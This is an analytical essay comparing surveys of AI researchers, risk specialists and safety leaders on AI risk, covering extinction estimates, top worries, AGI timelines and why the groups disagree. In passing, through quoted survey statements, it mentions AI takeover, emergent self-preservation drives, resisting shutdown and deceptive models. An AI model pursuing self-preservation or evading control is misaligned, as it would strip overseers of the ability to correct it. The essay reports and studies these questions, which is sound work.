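| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Machines replacing workers |
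| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Changes to relationships and social norms |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair treatment by AI systems |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
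| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth, well behind hype. Another 1.4% of the answers expressed no worry, and 1.0% expressed fear that progress in AI would stall.

The 3% figure depends heavily on how the team categorized the answers. The team put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, but put an answer about more capable systems eventually disempowering humans under disempowerment. AI Impacts puts both outcomes in a single question, so a fair comparison of the surveys requires adding the related categories together.

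Between 4% and 12% of answers had at least one of the last five codes in the table. The percentages for those five add up to 12%, but an answer that mentioned both extinction and alignment counted twice. Many answers had more than one code, since the percentages for all the codes add up to about 137%. No answer could have more than three, so the share with at least one of the five is no lower than 4%.

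Some of those answers were probably not about a catastrophe. A researcher who worries that a hospital's software is not "aligned with our interests" may be thinking of harm to patients next year. Some answers about catastrophe may also have been counted elsewhere, because a fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would belong under malicious use. Karanam says that few of the people who wrote about misuse described a specific case, so nobody can tell how many had mass deaths in mind. One of them ruled out a machine takeover and wrote that they worried about how people use far more "stupid" AI.

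The team also split near-term worries into separate categories, so these should be combined too. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The headline figure is too low, but the order is right, because even on the highest count, about twice as many researchers worried most about how people use AI as about losing control of it.

Non-response bias could change the percentages more than the ranking. If people who worry most about advanced AI were only half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 21% instead of 12%, or 6.6% instead of 3.4% on the narrow count. Most researchers would still have named something else.

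### What belief in AGI changes

Perhaps researchers rarely name existential risk because they do not expect AI to become powerful enough, an explanation the survey can partly test. Some 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither, though each used their own definition of AGI. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The latter group was more likely to name hype (10% against 2%).

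Doubt about AGI therefore explains some, but not most, of the low figure, because about 95% of the people who expected AGI also named something else. They were more likely than the sceptics to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Most of them seem to have thought first of things other than the danger a safety-focused researcher may associate with AGI.

According to Karanam, survey respondents in universities and in industry were about equally likely to name existential risk. This does not support Michael I. Jordan's impression that only young people at AI companies worry about it. Karanam takes the similarity as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread from a niche ideology into the mainstream. If she is right, researchers who use that language may have no tie to effective altruism, though some of the ideas may have come from there.

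O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Respondents' many worries about bad software, careless users and greedy companies fit that view. But the question was about their greatest worry, so the answers cannot show that they think other risks are unlikely. Half the respondents also thought AGI inevitable, which fits poorly with the "normal technology" view.

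### How 3% and 10% fit together

A computer vision researcher could think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but expect any such disaster to be decades away and put the chance of one in the next five years at 0.1%. She could also be 95% sure that fake videos will affect an important election within those five years, and know how to build software that detects them.

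A researcher could honestly tell AI Impacts that she puts the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10% and tell the UCL team that her biggest worry is "fake videos in elections". AI Impacts would count her among the half of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more, and the UCL team would count her among those worried about misinformation.

Her answer to the second question depends on what she means by worry, which the UCL team left for her to decide. Extinction would come first if she ranked dangers by expected deaths, but the videos would come first if she ranked them by how soon they will happen, how sure she is of them or how much she can do about them.

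For the two surveys to agree, many researchers must see a substantial risk but worry more about something else. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. In the UCL survey, at most 12% named anything like it as their main worry. If 51% of the UCL sample also put the risk at 10% or more, then at least three quarters of that group (39 out of 51) worried most about something else.

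Other evidence makes this large share believable. The same AI Impacts respondents were far more concerned about false information than about powerful AI with the wrong goals. AI Impacts also acknowledges that, anecdotally, AI researchers often express more concern about problems other than extinction, and adds that some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments.

A survey that asks for only one worry also doesn't record what researchers would rank second. If every researcher had feared disinformation most and extinction next, the UCL survey would have recorded 0% for extinction.

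Sceptics can still reply that researchers who mention extinction only when asked for a probability do not really believe the number they give. Neither survey can show how many respondents this describes, because the teams questioned different people. It would be better to ask the same people the open question first and then ask for a probability. If most of those who gave 10% could also explain how the disaster might happen, the sceptics' explanation would look weak.

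Until somebody does that, the UCL result is good evidence that extinction is not most researchers' top concern, but only weak evidence against the AI Impacts finding that many of them take the possibility seriously.

### Scientists who expect both harm and benefit

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard asked instead whether the same scientists expect AI to do both good and harm. They published their results in 2025, but the survey was evidently conducted in March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Those dates come from Bao's doctoral dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which appears to use the same survey.

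Bao defined an AI scientist as anyone at an American institution who was the corresponding author of an AI-related paper published between 2010 and 2020. The corresponding author, often a senior researcher, answers questions about the paper. Bao wrote to 29,655 of these scientists, and 2,352 (8%) completed at least four fifths of the survey. The search terms included "robot" and "data mining", so the list included people in fields far from computer science. Just under half the respondents worked in computer or information science, and 19% worked in medicine.

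The scientists rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). Five were benefits, such as better health and a stronger economy. The five risks were worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty, job losses and a change in "what it means to be human". None of the risks was extinction or loss of control, so the survey does not measure how many scientists feared either.

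The scientists rated the risks nearly the same as a sample of the American public had in 2020. The average score for "give some people too much power" was 5.2 among scientists and 5.1 among the public, and for job losses it was 5.0 and 5.1. But the scientists expected more benefits, scoring improvements in health at 5.3, compared with the public's 4.0, and a stronger economy at 5.2, compared with 3.7. The UCL team found the same pattern two years later.

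The researchers then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. The table compares the percentages that O'Donovan and colleagues give from the 2025 article with those in the dissertation.

| Attitude to AI | Scientists, 2025 article | Scientists, dissertation | Public, 2025 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks, high benefits) | 40.9% | 41% | 21.2% |
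| Ambiguous (middling on both) | 28.8% | 9% | 45.9% |
| Positive (high benefits, low risks) | 20.6% | 23% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical (low benefits, high risks) | 9.5% | 21% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent (low on both) | 0.2% | 6% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists, about 41% in both analyses, expected large benefits and large risks. The sizes of the smaller groups are much less certain because they depend on how the analyst divides the groups. Between the dissertation and the article, the sceptical share halved and the ambiguous share tripled, although the answers were largely the same.

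Ambivalence helps to explain why so many researchers see serious risks in AI and keep building it. Someone who expects AI to save lives and also to concentrate power has reasons both to continue and to ask for rules. The dissertation gives some support for this. On a five-point scale of agreement, the average score was 2.3 for the statement that advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its unknown risks, and 2.1 for the statement that society is prepared for the effects of AI. These scientists already leaned towards caution before ChatGPT, when the public argument over extinction had hardly begun and few of them can have been thinking about it.

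### AAAI members on scaling and AGI

In 2025 the AAAI, whose 2009 panel had been sceptical about loss of control, published the results of a survey for another panel on the future of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the 475 respondents as AAAI members. Being a member is a different test of expertise from having recently published at a leading conference, and people who answer such a survey may care more than others about the direction of the field.

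Of these respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, so many shared Yann LeCun's doubts about present methods. This is compatible with the UCL survey, in which 51% called AGI inevitable, because a researcher can expect it to come from a method nobody has invented yet. For the same reason, the 76% may think the danger is further off without thinking it is small.

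The figure is also easy to misread because AI companies keep changing their methods. A respondent who meant that larger models trained on more text would not reach AGI is not wrong if a company reaches it with another kind of training. The respondents answered before the models of 2026 existed, and some might answer differently now.

When asked about goals, 77% of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to the direct pursuit of AGI. The choice was lopsided because the first option is hard to oppose, and an engineer at a company that hopes to build AGI would probably say that she wants both. Still, the answers show that most respondents, unlike several of the largest AI companies, did not regard AGI as the field's main purpose. They could hold that view without thinking about extinction, for example because they thought a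 program that reads X-rays reliably would be more useful.

### Experts and the public

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, defined AI experts broadly, as people living in the United States who had written papers for, or spoken at, any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as research, so a lawyer who spoke about copyright could count as an expert. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 1,013 experts took part. Pew did not weight their answers, and warns that they represent only the people who responded.

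*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClean, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. When asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned, while 15% of experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited. The remaining 38% or so of each group were equally excited and concerned or gave no opinion.

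The gap between experts and the public varies by subject. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap*, citing Stanford University's annual AI report, says that 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to improve how people do their jobs. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Neither group was hopeful about elections, news or personal relationships, which is consistent with disinformation ranking near the top of the UCL list. O'Donovan and colleagues note in their account of the Pew survey that experts and the public also both wanted more regulation.

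The experts who gave Pew optimistic answers may still think AI could destroy humanity. Pew asked about AI's effect on one country over 20 years, and a person can expect that effect to be good while seeing a 5% or 10% chance of disaster later. Many AI Impacts respondents held a similar mix of views about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

The experts' optimism is also weak evidence that AI will turn out well. People who expect a technology to do good are more likely to make a career of it, so part of the gap between experts and the public may have existed before the experts learned anything about AI. But experts also know better than most people what present systems can do, and some of the public's pessimism may come from films and headlines. The surveys cannot separate these explanations.

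O'Donovan and colleagues write that their results support an idea from the sociology of science, that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people further away. That may be true of certainty, but the UCL respondents were more optimistic about AI's benefits than the British public. Fewer than 1% of them thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

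### The MIT panel of risk specialists

The most recent of these surveys produced by far the most alarming results, in large part because of whom it asked. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of harms from AI, shown by at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. People who built AI systems but had not worked on their risks would not have qualified, however experienced they were.

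The team contacted 826 experts, either directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. The panel included lawyers, policy advisers and ethicists, and at least one member worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. The results are therefore a guide to what risk specialists think, but they don't measure opinion among researchers outside the effective altruism community.

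The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. In the first round they gave ratings and reasons. In the second and third they saw how everyone else had answered, read the anonymous reasons and could change their answers. The anonymity helps experts judge an argument on its merits, regardless of who made it. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

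Experts rated only those of the 24 risks they knew about, so the number of answers per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). For example, an expert who split the points for false information 10, 20, 35, 22 and 13 would put the probability of catastrophe at 13% and the average severity at 3.08. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies take no further measures.

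| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. When they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%, though none fell below 5%. The estimate for misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%.

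These percentages are not comparable with the AI Impacts medians, because "catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy or privacy. A wave of cyberattacks that cost more than $100 billion would qualify even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but in one tournament they cite, an event counted as a catastrophe only if it killed at least 800 million people.

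Even with the low threshold, the estimates look too high when combined. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask about the combined risk and the disasters are probably linked. The categories also overlap, so an AI-designed virus could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. The links and the overlap both lower the total. But people who rate one danger at a time, each in their own speciality, may also overestimate every danger, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

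The team's last question was the most similar to UCL's. All the experts saw the full list of 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), deliberate disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). No risk was chosen by even a third of the panel, so specialists in AI risk were almost as divided about what to worry about as the much larger group that UCL had surveyed.

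Their choices also differed from their panel's severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth in severity. This may be partly because only people with relevant expertise rated the severity of each risk. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may also have considered factors that the severity scale left out. For example, someone who has seen a student or parent become dependent on a chatbot may worry about that more than about a cyberattack, even if she thinks the cyberattack would be far more destructive.

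## How far outside researchers differ from safety-focused ones, and why

The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. When AI Impacts asked researchers who had published work on AI a similar question in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18%.

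| | AI authors, December 2024 | Safety leaders, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 1% | 14% |
| Median | 10% | 25% |
| Upper quartile | 25% | 50% |
| Mean | 18% | 34% |

On these figures, safety leaders put the risk about twice as high as the AI authors do, but the groups overlap. About a quarter of the AI authors gave a figure at least as high as the typical safety leader's. The groups differ most at the low end, where about a quarter of the authors answered 1% or less and no safety leader answered below 5%. If a third of the authors answered below 5%, with an average of 1%, leaving them out would raise the authors' mean to about 27%, closing more than half the gap to the leaders' 34%.

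### Why the two polls don't quite match

The summit question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered plague would also count. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. AI Impacts asked only about AI, so the gap on AI alone may be smaller than the table suggests. The difference in deadlines makes the gap look smaller, because the leaders considered only the years to 2100, whereas the general AI Impacts wording set no time limit.

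AI Impacts also asked about disempowerment "similarly permanent and severe" to extinction, while the summit organisers asked about disempowerment without that qualifier. Some attendees counted futures in which people lose control but things may still go well, and one of them put extinction itself below 10%. AI also improved a great deal in the 14 months between the polls, so the researchers AI Impacts surveyed might give higher figures now.

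The choice of respondents probably matters more than the wording. One researcher in the field complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain set of views, given them memos promoting those views, and then reported their agreement as a finding. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but accepted that the summit had selected for people with those views. The 25% is therefore the opinion of one influential group within AI safety.

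In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, and 44 replied. He first asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people who deployed them intended, and the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. His wording covers much more than extinction, including a future in which people live comfortably for ever but miss most of what they could have achieved.

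The MIRI staff who replied gave an average probability of about 80% on the second question, and the OpenAI staff gave about 21%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the first risk above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58%) did.

Another team polled 75 people at many of the same organisations at about the same time and got a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, although its definition also included deliberate misuse. The form may have lowered the answers, because it listed 14 probabilities below 10% and only two above 90%. The medians from these two polls of much the same community were 20 points apart (10% and 30%), a wider gap than the 15 points between the safety leaders and the AI authors. The exact size of the difference between safety-focused and outside researchers is therefore unknown.

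The direction of the difference is clearer, because Field put the same statements to both groups in one survey. The table gives average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
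| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

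The groups disagreed most about how large the danger is and whether people could simply switch off a dangerous system. They hardly differed on whether safety work wastes time, an idea that people in industry rejected most firmly. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. If so, one unusual respondent could have noticeably changed any of these figures.

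### What each group wants done

Seventy-two per cent of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey wanted society to give safety research more priority. The summit organisers assumed this and asked the leaders where any additional effort should go, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The leaders most wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 leaders asked for more. Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger the field is best known for, scored −0.14. When the organisers asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy came top. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14.

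These answers were about where to put additional effort, so they don't mean the leaders have stopped worrying about misalignment. At least one attendee said they had favoured whatever seemed most neglected. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards less.

Still, the leaders' first choice is close to a worry that people outside the movement have had for years. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors complained in 2023 that the pause letter ignored the concentration of power, and the MIT panel of risk specialists ranked that danger second among its concerns. A critic of AI companies and a safety leader could both support a law against using AI for mass surveillance, even if they disagreed completely about superintelligence.

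Specialists in technical safety also favour work that an outside researcher might support. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas, and 53 rated the areas they knew. These respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance, meaning how far solving its main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses), and on tractability, meaning how much $10 million could achieve in two years. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two average scores. Monitoring of AI agents, for example, averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, which gave it 19.7 out of a possible 25.

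That was the fourth-highest result. Forecasting which abilities new models will have came first, followed by tests of whether models help with weapons of mass destruction and tests for deception. Tests of hacking ability came fifth. The order means little, since some areas had only three or four ratings, but the top of the list is mostly practical measurement, and theory ranked lower. An engineer who worries most about criminals, the most common answer in the University College London survey, has her own reasons to want the hacking tests.

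The two groups are further apart on disinformation, jobs and bias. Outside researchers often name these as their main worry, but none is among the safety leaders' top choices. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left social questions and governance off their list, so their survey can't show how safety specialists would rank a study of biased lending compared with a study of deceptive models.

### What happened when the two sides talked

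Polls cannot show whether the groups would agree after hearing each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, tried to find out in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who described the tournament in a post written with the institute, 169 people took part from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI or on other threats such as pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The tournament had four stages and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

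The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the estimates were 12% and 2.13%. Four months of discussion had hardly changed either group's estimates.

The experts were not representative of outside researchers. According to the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts across all subjects had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Even so, the AI experts' 3% was below the 5% median of the AI authors surveyed by AI Impacts that summer, though its question also covered disempowerment.

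Readers of the results suspected that the participants had not engaged properly with the arguments. Scott Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that many of them might never have encountered the case for extinction by AI. The institute therefore ran a smaller and much more intensive study in April and May 2023, funded by Open Philanthropy. The study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI risk, whom the researchers found largely through Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider EA community.

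The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity and put questions to specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after |
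|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

The strict definition of catastrophe required humanity to die out or collapse beyond recovery, with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. But the sides also disagreed about smaller disasters. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

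Such stubbornness is common when scientists collaborate with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars asked said such a collaboration had changed someone's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said the answer was complicated. Those scholars could at least test their disagreements by running an experiment together, which forecasters cannot do for predictions about the year 2100.

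The tournament's organisers later suggested that participants had looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so about distant events because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The forecasts that have come due don't favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found that accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk.

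For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers about several sizes of disaster. Superforecasters were no less worried than experts about accidents and attacks that kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such an event by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%.

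The experts gave much lower figures for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and these depended on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| Chance of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts put the chance of mass death at no more than 10%, even if AI overtakes people by 2030. The safety leaders gave 25% without assuming rapid progress, but their estimate also covered disempowerment without deaths. The experts were closer to the leaders on the danger of authoritarian rule. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

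### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Safety-focused people often say that outside researchers would worry more if they knew the arguments better. Field tested this by asking his 111 respondents how well they knew four terms from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine will try to keep running and gain resources whatever its goal, as in Stuart Russell's coffee robot example. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) For the alignment problem itself, 33% had little or no knowledge.

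Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off and that others exaggerated the risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should be concerned. The second group knew the safety literature better. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

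Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in this knowledge are associated with only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

The few safety researchers in the sample could account for most of that correlation. They were about 9% of respondents and scored some 1.7 points lower than everyone else on the "overstated" item. Suppose they also rated their knowledge of the term two points higher on its five-point scale, where a typical person differs from the average by about 1.3 points. These two differences alone would create a correlation of about −0.18, even if knowledge made no difference among the other researchers.

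Field also measured familiarity with terms, but people can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of his respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence," but half agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what it means.

He also tried to change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random: Russell on alignment, Leopold Aschenbrenner on rapid progress towards superintelligence, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, or a news article that did not mention AGI. Readers liked Russell's passage best. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance, and the passages' effects did not differ measurably. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, and five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge affects people's views.

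Longer exposure to the arguments had little effect on the superforecasters in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. After a median of 80 hours, they could explain the other side's views much as that side would, but they still put the risk at 0.12%. However, the team had chosen them because they put the risk below 1% in the earlier tournament, where they had already heard some of the arguments. Machine learning researchers who have never considered the subject may be easier to persuade.

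Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers in 2022, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Field, who drew his nine statements from 42 of the transcripts, reports that Gates found the researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical writing. So some of them may have already encountered the arguments, but in a form they didn't take seriously. If so, giving them more reading of the same kind would not help.

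Field's correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and worry about AI could have two explanations. Learning about the concept may make researchers worried, or researchers who are already worried may be more likely than their colleagues to read about the subject and learn the term. A survey conducted on a single date can't show which came first.

An experiment could test whether learning about AI safety makes researchers more worried or whether worried researchers are more likely to go into the field. A university consortium could recruit 1,000 new doctoral students in machine learning and record their estimates of the risk from AI. It would randomly assign half of them to a 20-hour course on AI safety that included the best objections, and the other half to an equally long course on something else, such as the energy use of data centres. A year later it would ask everyone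 again. If learning causes concern, the safety group should have become more worried than the other group. If the two groups gave the same answers, but students who later took safety jobs had already been more worried at the start, selection would be the better explanation. The consortium would have to pay all the students to answer the second time, because those who were bored or unconvinced by the course might otherwise drop out.

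### Worried people choosing safety work

Selection could produce a gap as large as the observed one (18% versus 34%) even if nobody learned anything that changed their estimate. Suppose four researchers put the risk at 1%, 5%, 15% and 40%, roughly the spread among AI authors. Their mean is 15%. If a person's chance of going into safety work is proportional to their estimate, the one at 40% is forty times as likely to go as the one at 1%, and the mean among those who go is 30%, about twice the original.

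The forty-to-one figure is a guess. People also choose safety work for the salaries, for the interesting problems, or because they think even a 1% risk deserves attention. One of the sceptics in the 2023 debate wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But some selection is certain, because few people spend their careers on a danger they consider imaginary. That selection would also explain why low answers are missing from the summit poll.

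In Bensinger's 2021 poll, staff at MIRI, which had long warned that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, gave very different answers from staff at OpenAI, which was trying to build advanced AI. This suggests that selection continues inside the field, with people joining the organisation that matches their opinion, though they may instead have come to agree with their colleagues after they arrived. The forecasters in the 2023 debate expected their peers to influence them. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for each side, one of the most informative signs was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think people mostly treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though conformity could have the same effect.

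Selection doesn't show which group is right, because it affects AI authors too. Their field attracts optimists, and many authors would lose income and status if governments slowed it down. An unselected opinion would have to come from people who neither build AI nor work on its dangers, but such people usually know less about it. Superforecasters come closest, and they gave the lowest estimates of extinction risk, but their record is mostly on questions that resolve within two years.

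### Earlier and later dates for AGI

Safety leaders expect powerful AI sooner than AI authors do. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, where AGI meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. AI authors gave 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for machines that can do every occupation. The gap is nine or 65 years, depending on the AI Impacts question used, and neither question quite matches the summit's.

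*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms top professionals in every occupation except those involving physical work. The experts may be underestimating the pace of progress. In April and May 2026, they predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. While the survey was still open, a new result put one model at 3.1 hours.

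How fast people expect AI to progress affects how much risk they see. On the institute's panel, the same experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. By those estimates, a researcher who switched from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress would see five times the risk without changing any other opinion. One reason the forecasters gave was that rapid progress leaves governments less time to adapt.

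But differences in when people expect AGI don't fully explain the gap in risk estimates. Among the safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner gave only slightly higher risks (a correlation of −0.25). In the 2023 debate, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100, and the concerned participants gave 88%.

They disagreed about what would happen after that. The concerned side's median estimate of the year when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics thought a machine could be brilliant at office work and still depend on people for physical tasks and many awkward exceptions. The two sides gave similar chances of AI causing at least one very bad outcome over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population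 or widespread misery. The concerned participants put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how quickly capable machines would gain power, which can't be settled by forecasting when AGI will arrive.

### Different standards of evidence

The sceptics in that debate argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned participants argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Both descriptions are reasonable. The important difference is which outcome each side treats as the default, and it leads to very different estimates. If extinction takes five steps, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 0.1%. If survival takes five safeguards, each with a 95% chance of holding, the risk that at least one fails is 23%. These figures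 almost exactly match the two sides' starting estimates.

The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that new technologies have not killed everyone. The concerned participants started from the example of humans, a more intelligent species whose spread led to the extinction of many large mammals. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. The sceptics replied that such arguments have often been wrong and that nobody should rely on them without real examples.

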